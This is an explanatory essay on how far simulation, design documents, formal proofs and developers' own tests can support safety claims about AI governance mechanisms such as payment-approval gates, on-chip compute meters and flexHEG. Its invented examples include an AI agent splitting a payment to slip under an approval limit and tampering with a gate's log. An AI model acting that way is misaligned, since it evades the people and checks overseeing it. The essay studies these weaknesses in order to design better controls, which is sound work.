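# Which safety claims simulation on synthetic data can support

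## Specified, simulated and tested safety properties

A safety claim is a statement that a named system keeps a named harm below a stated level, under stated conditions, with a stated confidence. Engineers support such claims with design documents and proofs, test suites, runs on synthetic data (data produced by a program rather than recorded from the world), and trials of the finished system in use. Makers of self-driving cars and medical devices have long argued about how much real testing a simulation can replace. The argument now extends to AI governance mechanisms, the technical or organisational tools (such as permission gates, compute meters, off-switches and audits) meant to monitor, verify or limit what an AI system or its developer does. Designers often call these mechanisms safe or ready when they exist only on paper or have run only on synthetic data.

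In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software, pay its suppliers. A gate between the agent and the bank must hold any payment above $10,000 until a human approves it. The designers test the gate with a script that generates 1,000,000 payment requests, all above the limit and without approval. The gate blocks them all, and the designers report that it is safe.

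Real organisations use controls much like this one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to guide companies that deploy agents. The framework gives "making a payment above a predefined amount" as an example of a step that should wait for human approval. One of its case studies concerns Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent must keep the monthly bank transfer within a ceiling that the company declares before each run.

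### The parts of a safety claim

Nobody can check "the gate is safe" as it stands, because it leaves out nearly everything that would make it true or false.

A safety claim about the gate must first specify the system it covers. That could be the software alone, or it could also include the person who approves payments and whatever keeps the agent from reaching the bank by another route. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that human approval is an action a governance mechanism can invoke, not a mechanism itself, and that an agent can reach the approval step through a series of individually innocent moves. If the approver clicks "yes" to everything, the software can work perfectly and still let bad payments through, a failure that a claim about the software alone does not cover. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, since a very low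 rate may indicate rubber-stamping.

The designers need to define the harm just as carefully. If the harm is "a payment above $10,000 leaves without approval", an agent that sends $30,000 as three payments of $10,000 has not broken the rule, though the company would probably want the gate to catch it. The designers have to decide whether the claim covers split payments. They then specify the conditions: which agent, which payment interface, how many requests an hour, and whether anyone is trying to defeat the gate.

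That leaves level and confidence, which are easily confused. The level describes how the system handles payments, for example that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unapproved requests above the limit get through. Confidence is how sure the people making the claim are entitled to be that this level holds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) follows the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby in treating confidence as a degree of belief in the main claim, most naturally written as a probability. The paper works with the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which includes a system and a harm but has the word "unacceptable" in place of a level.

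Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, presents the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and similarly warns device makers against asking a question as broad as "Is the device safe?" For an implant, the paper suggests asking instead whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading.

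A usable claim about the gate might be that release 4, together with the finance team's approval desk, lets through fewer than 1 in 100,000 unapproved requests above $10,000. The designers would hold this with 95% confidence, and only for requests that come from the company's own purchasing agent through its ordinary payment interface, with no outsider controlling that agent. This claim is clumsy, but it is specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong. The million requests test only a small part of it, because they exercised the software and left out the approval desk. Statisticians can use a run without failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for requests that arrive the way the script produced them.

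### One mechanism, three statuses

A *specified* property is stated in a design, policy or proof but has not yet been observed in a running system. A *simulated* property has been observed, but only on generated inputs or in a modelled environment. A *tested* property has been observed in the system as built, either under the conditions of its intended use or on real cases drawn from them.

Suppose the gate has also run for a month in the company's live payment system, and no request went over $10,000. The designers checked the log and found a complete record for each of the 4,200 requests, with amount, payee, time and decision, so the log format is tested. The blocking rate is only simulated, because the gate had nothing to block that month and all the evidence about blocking comes from the script. The design document also states that the agent cannot change the gate's settings or delete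 its log. Nobody has tried to make the agent do either, so resistance to tampering is only specified.

So each of the gate's properties has its own status, and the gate as a whole has none. NASA's handbook chapter on product verification already has space engineers record results this way, in a matrix that traces compliance for each requirement separately. A readiness level, by contrast, ranks a whole technology.

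When we discuss a mechanism as a whole, the evidence for its best-supported property can seem to support the rest. A month of tidy logs, for example, can make a gate look proven. Sure (2026) argues in *CAGE-1*, a framework for judging whether companies' agents are ready to deploy, that logs can prove what happened but do not by themselves prove that the control held before an action took effect. In Sure's example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the instruction until the approval condition is met. The log could have every field filled in even if the payment went out too early.

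Published papers also mix specified, simulated and tested properties, sometimes within a few pages. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on controls for AI agents that act through physical hardware, contains a proof that no request bypasses its governance pipeline. This property is specified, because the proof relies on the architecture specification, which allows exactly one channel from the agent to the machinery. If a builder later adds a maintenance port, the proof is still correct for the design but no longer applies to the machine.

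The same paper derives a detection rate for violations, and that result has a different basis. It assumes that each trial draws its environment at random from a set of profiles, where profile *i* comes up with probability *w<sub>i</sub>* and the monitor catches a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of the violations in it. The overall rate is the weighted average:

$$\text{detection rate} = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

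A hypothetical monitor that catches 99% of violations in easy surroundings and 60% in hard ones scores 95.1% overall if nine in ten trials are easy. The same monitor scores 79.5% if half are easy. A simulated detection rate therefore depends partly on the mix of trials someone chose.

*APEX* (2026), which tests a spending control for agents that buy access to online services, also combines an observed result with a claim about how the software works. In its experiments, a spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with payment without a policy. The paper adds that with the policy in place, spending "stops deterministically at configured limits". This second claim covers every possible request, so a set of experimental runs cannot establish it.

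Whether a property counts as specified, simulated or tested also depends on the evidence a reader has. IMDA's account of Terminal 3 describes hardware that blocks out-of-scope actions before they execute and a ledger that nobody can alter, but it doesn't report how many transfers were blocked or how many tampering attempts were made. The company's engineers may have seen these protections work many times, but for anyone relying on the case study, the properties are only specified.

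### Where synthetic data come from

The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) lists several ways to produce synthetic data: rule-based systems, mathematical models such as physical simulations, statistical models, including generative AI, and hybrids of these. The generator is the program or model that produces the data, together with the assumptions built into it.

Rules are the simplest safety properties to simulate. The gate's script generates each request by picking a supplier from a list, picking an amount above $10,000 and leaving the approval field empty. Every request violates the rule by definition.

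A physical simulation computes what would happen from a model of how things behave. This is the main method for cars and implants. Payments involve little physics, so the nearest equivalent would be a model of the bank's network with its delays and outages. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, point out that simulators often rest on idealised assumptions that leave out friction, sensor delays or changes in light, and that their output tends to lack the noise and rare events of real data. The sim-to-real gap is the resulting difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real case.

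Generative models learn patterns from examples and produce new examples that resemble them. For the gate, the designers could prompt a language model to play a dishonest purchasing agent and write requests with plausible cover stories. These requests would be more varied than the script's, but the assumptions behind them would be harder to identify.

In medicine, "synthetic data" usually implies resemblance to some real dataset. In *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation*, Hendricks-Sturrup, Emmott and Nafie (2025) quote an FDA glossary in which synthetic data "are intended to mimic" the properties and relationships of real patient data, and they recommend defining the term by how the data are used. The company has no record of its agent trying to overspend, so the gate's million requests don't mimic real data and contain only the designers' idea of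 what overspending looks like.

### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply at the extremes. Most real evaluations combine real parts with stand-ins.

**Real code with invented inputs.** Even if the designers ran the million requests through the software that the company will use, the blocking rate is still simulated, because it depends on which requests arrive, and the script chose those. But if the gate had released even one synthetic request that it should have blocked, such as one with the amount in yen, the designers would have found a real defect in the code. IMDA's framework includes a similar evaluation, in which Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, checked whether an internal agent system at the property company City Developments Limited kept users to the data they had rights to. The testers used seven user accounts and four business domains, and had restricted users ask increasingly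 indirect questions, such as a property-side user asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Any leak would have been real, but a refusal shows only that one invented question did not extract the data.

**Recorded data replayed through a simulator.** Suppose the company feeds last year's payment requests to the gate inside a model of its payment system, and 300 of them exceed the limit. If the gate considers only the current request, its decisions on those 300 are tested, because the real software handled real cases. Everything after the first hold is simulated. In the recording, each payment went through and the agent carried on from there. An agent that meets a refusal might retry, split the sum or look for another route, and the simulator has to make up that step because the recording doesn't contain it. Sure recommends replaying an action under changed authority, policy or evidence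 to see whether the refusal stands. This is a good check on the logic, but its result is also simulated because the altered case never occurred.

**The real system in a laboratory.** Here the agent, the gate and a finance clerk are real and the bank is a dummy. IMDA advises testing in an environment that mirrors production as closely as possible, while weighing realism against the danger of giving agents access to consequential tools too early. When Google and Singaporean agencies tried out an agent that operates a computer, they ran it against real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment (a working copy set apart from live use), so the reviewers could see how it handled usage limits and slow loading that nobody had scripted. A laboratory trial of the gate tests the path from request to hold if the staging interface is the same as the one in live use. It does not test the clerk's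 vigilance, because the behaviour of a clerk who knows that a trial is on and sees ten requests in a morning is little evidence of how the same clerk would handle two hundred on the last day of the quarter.

NASA classifies modelling and simulation as "analysis", separate from "test". But its tests can use prototypes and breadboards (rough working assemblies) under controlled conditions, so a property tested in NASA's sense may not be tested in the sense used here.

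A workable rule is to list what the property depends on and check whether the trial used a stand-in for any of it. If it did, the property counts as simulated until someone shows that the stand-in makes no difference. This rule is strict, and one could fairly object that every trial has some stand-in, since even a trial on real payments uses last year's in place of next year's. The line between simulated and tested therefore depends on evidence about the stand-ins, which is what engineers mean by validation.

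### Verification, validation and the decision at stake

Verification checks that a model or system was built as specified. Validation checks that a model matches the world, or that a system does its job there, well enough for the intended use. For a product, NASA asks "Was the end product realized right?" in verification and "Was the right end product realized?" in validation. For a simulation model, Pathmanathan describes verification as checking whether programmers implemented the mathematics correctly and estimating the numerical error, and validation as comparing the model with real-world observations.

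In the gate example, both the gate and the script need checking. Verifying the script means confirming that it produces unapproved requests above $10,000. Validating it would mean comparing those requests with what agents do when they overstep, but the designers have nothing to compare them with. The million blocked requests help verify the gate by showing that it meets its requirement on those inputs, but calling it "safe" would also require validating it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), written partly in light of the findings on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, assesses verification and validation separately so that a high score on one cannot hide a low score on the other.

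How much validation is enough depends on the *context of use*, meaning the role and scope of the simulation in answering a specific question about the real world (the FDA's "question of interest"), including whether other evidence will help to answer it. Pathmanathan combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision to get the "model risk". Both are low if the designers use the million requests to choose which of two versions to try next, so the script is enough, but both are high if the same run is the only evidence for letting the agent pay suppliers unattended. This scheme comes from a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The FDA follows it in its device guidance, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a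 draft guidance on drugs, applies the same concepts to AI models.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. In a safety case for the gate, the argument about tampering would rest on one sentence of a design document, and a reviewer could see that. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the argument at deployment instead of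 developing it alongside the system from design to retirement. An argument written that late, they warn, can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

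## What specifications and formal proofs show

A design document can show that a requirement is explicit, consistent with the other requirements, and testable once the system exists. For example, the payment gate's design document states that the agent cannot delete the gate's log, and a tester could check this by instructing an agent to try. However detailed the document is, it provides no evidence about whether the attempt would succeed.

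Proposals to govern AI through its chips illustrate this well, because they contain a lot of careful engineering and very little working hardware.

### Designs for counting compute

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition). But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, none of the EU, the US or the UK has an independent technical way to check the FLOP figures that developers report. An on-chip meter would count the operations inside the chip.

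Ansari compares three designs for such a meter. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters already present in Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Another design places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the logic it controls and the chip fails. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. This estimate is a good reason to think the blocks would fit, but it isn't evidence that they would count correctly or survive an attack.

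The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and everything else, reads the data and instructions that pass through, and signs certificates about what the chip has done. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can destroy the chip. A state could use the certificates to prove that it had trained a model with fewer than some number of FLOPs without revealing how it did so.

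A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), gives the engineering details and lists 25 requirements. Some are easy to check, such as the requirements that developers could deploy the system at scale by 2027 and that the added cost should stay around 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations demand the system. Others, such as "infrequent false positives", have no number attached, so nobody can yet say whether a device meets them.

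Writing the requirements down also exposes conflicts between them before anyone pays for an enclosure. The enclosure has to keep attackers out, but a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure also needs holes for cooling air. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that lets air through without a direct line of sight to the chip.

### The FLOP-counting scheme

Large training runs use thousands of chips, so the guarantee processors have to combine their counts. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips together performed only 3,000 operations.

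Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data. The whole log travels with any data that leaves the chip. When processor *j* receives a log from processor *k*, it updates its entry for each chip *i* to the higher of the two values:

$$L_j[i] \leftarrow \max(L_j[i],\, L_k[i]), \qquad \text{total}_j = \sum_i L_j[i]$$

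Chip A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right answer.

A developer could still cheat by disguising the results of an earlier training run as outside data. The design therefore requires an auditor to vouch for outside data, or imposes a delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOPs per run and a delay of three months, a developer who chained runs together would need at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOPs.

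A careful reader can check all of this on paper, and the counting rule is sound. But Petrie and Aarne assume that each guarantee processor has an up-to-date count of the operations on its own chip, from performance counters, power use or some other source. The scheme correctly adds up the counts from thousands of these processors, but someone still has to show that each count is accurate.

### Design estimates and missing hardware

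Most of the figures in the flexHEG reports are calculations from published chip specifications or judgements about engineering effort. Encryption is typical. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, encryption takes roughly 75 operations per byte, and the chip can perform about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second. The share of the chip's capacity that encryption would need is therefore:

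$$\frac{900 \times 10^{9} \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

The same calculation gives 11% for encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne call these order-of-magnitude estimates and warn that real performance depends heavily on implementation. They expect a working version to cost $10 million to $100 million. If it is easy to integrate with existing hardware, they expect deployment in two to four years. The only existing flexHEG prototype they mention measures power use.

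Ansari cites an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and adds that no published work shows how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews and outlined a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, which is about as much as a design study can achieve. They still conclude that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that states could probably get around the hardware-based checks until research makes substantial progress.

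Harack, Trager and colleagues sound more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They find that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. This is mostly compatible with Baker and colleagues' findings, since both groups describe what people could build.

Summaries of these proposals can easily leave out the conditions they depend on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that stop at a fixed FLOP limit, and a table rates their tamper resistance as "High". The same table estimates several years of necessary research and lists the caps as dependent on flexHEG, so "High" can only describe what the designers intend. It also lists a remaining risk of task splitting, in which a user divides a large job into parts that each stay under the limit.

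*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. It estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which off-the-shelf hardware can handle. According to the paper, a demonstration on one server or rack should be "almost fully representative" of large deployments, because scaling up just means adding more of the same hardware.

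That may be true of this device, but it is a prediction, and similar predictions can fail. Petrie and Aarne considered having every flexHEG device store a complete record of a shared workload, with each chip adding about 10 kilobytes a second. A trial on one rack of 72 chips could succeed because the record would grow by less than a megabyte a second. The trial would not reveal that with a million chips the record would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

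### The form of a proof

A formal proof can establish much more than a design document. Engineers describe the system and the requirement in a mathematical language and then derive the requirement step by step, usually with a program that checks each step. The result has this form:

$$(M \land A) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x\; P(x)$$

Here *M* is the statement that the system behaves as the model describes, *A* is the set of assumptions about the system's surroundings, and *P(x)* is the statement that the property holds for input *x*. If *M* and all the assumptions in *A* are true, the property holds for every input.

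Suppose the payment gate stores each amount as a 64-bit whole number. That allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different amounts, so the designers' million test requests covered at most one in 18 trillion of them. A gate with a fault at only one amount would almost certainly pass those tests. A proof that the gate holds every unapproved payment above $10,000 covers all the amounts, and testing could match it only by trying every amount.

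But as with the single-channel proof for embodied agents, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The designers might assume that amounts are in dollars, that only a human can fill in the approval field, and that the agent has no other route to the bank.

The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that a proof assumes to be correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work and counts formal models of components such as the processor among these parts. If any of these parts is wrong, the guarantee can fail even though every step of the proof is correct.

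### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. This is notoriously hard to program correctly, so it is an attractive target for proof.

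The researchers read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and looked for ways each could fail. They also attacked the running systems with a fuzzer, a tool that creates difficult conditions such as duplicated network packets and half-finished disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They reported the bugs to the developers, who confirmed or fixed nearly all of them.

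They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed protocols (the verified core) | 0 | None, after more than eight months of searching |
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system) | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program as verified |
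| Specification | 2 | A check compared the wrong variable and could never fail |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the systems with proofs. They also looked at known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs and found many in the protocols. The proofs seem to have eliminated protocol bugs, as they were meant to.

Most of the remaining bugs came from false assumptions about the environment in which the systems ran. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each client request in one piece, but the network can deliver a request in several pieces, which made the server crash. Another Verdi crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The function computed the right answer but ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, so it did not rule out this failure. Nine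 of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, a serious failure in systems designed to keep running.

The other specification bug is more worrying for anyone relying on a proof, because it led to a disagreement about what the system was supposed to do. IronFleet's code ensured that a request took effect only once even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests were payments, the company could pay a supplier twice even with a fully verified system. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it part of the property they had set out to prove, and they added a comment to the code to clarify this.

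The study covers three research prototypes and 16 bugs, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also concentrated on source code and specifications, and might have missed bugs in other trusted parts. But later work on other kinds of software has found a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Most of its bugs were in the unverified last stage, which prints the instructions.

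A proof can also succeed because the specification is wrong. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes finding non-trivial bugs, some of them years old, in the specifications of verified programs. Some checks were in code that the program could never reach, so no run could violate them and the verification tool reported success.

Code can also lack a guarantee that its design provides. Raft, the protocol in Verdi, has a published formal specification, and many companies have written their own implementations of the protocol. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in several of these and attributes them to programmers' assumptions and gaps in the specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also credits the specification with preventing many more bugs.

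These results suggest examining the interfaces around the verified part when someone presents a proof about a governance mechanism. In the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, the interfaces that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. The testing tools they built for those interfaces could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For the payment gate, a reviewer could skip the verified rule and examine the code that reads the amount, records the approval and sends the instruction to the bank.

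### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proof for much larger claims. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model predicts, in mathematical terms, what the AI system's actions would do to its surroundings. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee would be quantitative, for example an upper limit on the probability of a certain harm.

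The main attraction of a proof is that it covers situations no tester thought of. In a small example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, a neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool extracted the learned algorithm and turned it into ordinary code. The researchers could then prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training. The speaker argues that selling artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling drugs without them is.

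Supporters also point to past successes with ordinary software. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (nicknamed Davidad) cites a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. He says it showed that engineers can build systems "completely free of exploitable bugs in the software domain". This claim covers only software, so an attacker may still be able to use a physical weakness. The Fonseca study is also a reason to check the list of assumptions before accepting "completely".

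Critics object that nobody has a good enough world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be hard to get data on starting conditions accurate enough for strong proofs. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology. The speaker thinks a useful proof there would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He or she supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

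The social world is at least as hard to model. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, acknowledge that a chip cannot detect whether someone is searching for a software vulnerability to repair it or to exploit it. The computation may be the same in both cases. A proof about the chip could therefore be correct without defining "misuse".

Some supporters reply that the limited use of formal methods so far is weak evidence about the next decade. They expect defenders to face much more powerful adversaries, which would make strong guarantees more valuable, and AI systems to get better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. This is a good reply to the objection that proofs are too laborious, but a weaker one to the objection about world models, because a proof still needs a true description of the world, however easy it is to produce.

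A better reply is that the model doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, and that the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most δ. Then:

$$\Pr(\text{harm in the world}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

An imperfect model can still support a useful guarantee if its error, δ, is small. If the proof gives a limit of one in a million but the model could be off by one percentage point, the real limit is just over 1%, and proving a stricter limit for the model would barely change it. The proof also cannot supply δ, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

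For some properties, designers can avoid most of this problem by assuming very little. A proof about the payment gate can cover any requests the agent might send, in any order, so it doesn't require a theory of how the agent thinks. Nobody knows how to prove "this AI system will not help to cause an epidemic" with so few assumptions, because whether it is true depends on biology and on what people do with the system's output. The critics are right about claims of that kind, at least for now, but their objection is much weaker against proofs about gates, meters and the processors that run them.

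Most work on chips since 2025 is in this more tractable area. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider flexHEG's software and the logic of its guarantee processor good candidates for verification, but think the physical enclosure is much less suitable, so a proof would leave out the part a physical attacker would target. AI tools are also speeding up the work. Hasan, Hasan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, survey their use at every stage from identifying threats to formal verification, and conclude that engineers should still check the output against simulations and formal reasoning.

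*Granite* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that a processor meets a contract about what it computes and what information it may leak. The proof removes the need to trust the processor's detailed circuit design, but users still need to trust about 700 lines of specification, the proof checker, the program that converts the circuits into a standard hardware language, and the models of the memory system and the external world.

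## What a developer's own test suite shows

Most governance software has no machine-checked proof. Its developers usually rely on a self-test suite, a set of tests that they write and run themselves. Each test pairs an input with an expected output and passes if the software returns that output. Developers rerun the suite after every change, so they notice when a fix in one place breaks something elsewhere.

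One test for the payment gate might send an unapproved request for $12,000 and expect the answer "hold". If the suite has *n* tests, with inputs $x_i$ and expected outputs $y_i$, a full pass establishes that:

$$\text{gate}(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

A passing test suite covers only the *n* inputs it tests, on one version of the software, whereas a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. The developers also chose the expected outputs, so if they misunderstood what the gate should do, a test can pass because the gate's output and the expected output are wrong in the same way.

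Despite the name, a self-test suite usually shows only *simulated* properties, because its inputs are invented.

### Coverage and planted faults

Suppose the core of the gate is this short function:

```python
def gate(amount, approved):
    if amount > 10000 and not approved:
        return "hold"
    return "pay"
```

The developers write three tests. An unapproved $12,000 should be held, an approved $12,000 should go through, and so should an unapproved $500.

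*Code coverage* is the share of the code that runs during the tests. These three tests run every line, so line coverage is 100%. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a line that never ran could contain any mistake. High coverage is weaker evidence, since a suite could run every line without checking a single output.

*Mutation testing* checks whether the suite would notice a fault. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If no test fails, the suite has missed that fault. Here are four faults that a tool might plant in the gate:

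| Planted fault | Original three tests | With two more tests, at $10,000 and $10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | Caught | Caught |
| `not` disappears | Caught | Caught |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Missed | Caught |
| The limit becomes 11000 | Missed | Caught |

With five tests, the suite covers every line and catches every planted fault. An agent can still send $30,000 as three unapproved payments of $10,000, and the gate will pay all three. One of the new tests lists "pay" as the correct result for an unapproved payment of $10,000.

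The function keeps no record of earlier payments. Coverage and mutation testing both compare the suite with the code that exists, so they are poor at revealing a check that nobody wrote. To find this gap, somebody has to start from the harm and ask how an agent could cause it. Some developers have done so. Limenex's *Agentic AI execution governance layer*, for example, describes a package that keeps running totals to catch "the 50th $10 charge".

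### Shared mistakes

If the gate's developers had thought of split payments, they would probably have written code to stop them. They didn't think of them, so they also had no reason to write a test. Somebody else could write the tests, but this works well only if different people overlook different things.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a closely related assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, that output should be much more reliable than any single program's. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

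In one experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each student debugged their own program, which then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program already tested on several million cases.

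Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 (including those six) were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Knight and Leveson then used the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same input if their failures were independent:

$$P(\text{two or more fail}) = 1 - P(\text{none fails}) - P(\text{exactly one fails})$$

With the observed rates, this gives about 130 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. The gap is far too large to be chance.

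The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits picked up from teachers at one university cannot fully explain them. Some came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs.

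Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed a casual process, that the testing was inadequate, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. Avizienis and colleagues had run a six-version experiment in which only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 they removed before acceptance. They thought a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults Knight and Leveson found.

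Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, faults that looked unrelated often caused such shared failures. They found no sign that the six-version experiment had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. As for quality, their own programs had lower failure rates than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

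The strongest part of the reply is a replication in which a NASA-led group ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, co-wrote the published version, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

The critics were right that the programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson had said that the result might not extend to other applications. Knight and Leveson had also never claimed that separate versions are useless. In their experiment, a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut the rate to about 1 in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have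 expected a system about 40 times more reliable than the real one.

Knight and Leveson compared programmers with each other, not with testers, so this is indirect evidence about testing. They argued that people who write test data are likely to make the programmers' common errors too, and cited a 1988 study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. The argument seems plausible for the payment gate. A separate tester who reads "hold any payment above $10,000" may well think about one payment at a time, as the developers did. A tester who started from a different document, such as a list of past frauds, would be more likely to catch the mistake.

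Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra programs, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Developers can also now easily get both the code and its tests from the same model. It would be unwise to assume that the code and tests have independent blind spots, since even strangers at universities 3,000 miles apart shared some.

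### Rechecks of AI-written patches

AI coding provides much more recent evidence of how often software passes its tests but is still wrong. The SWE-bench benchmark is built from real issues in open-source Python projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code) to resolve each issue, and the patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Most rechecks of these patches use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for quality.

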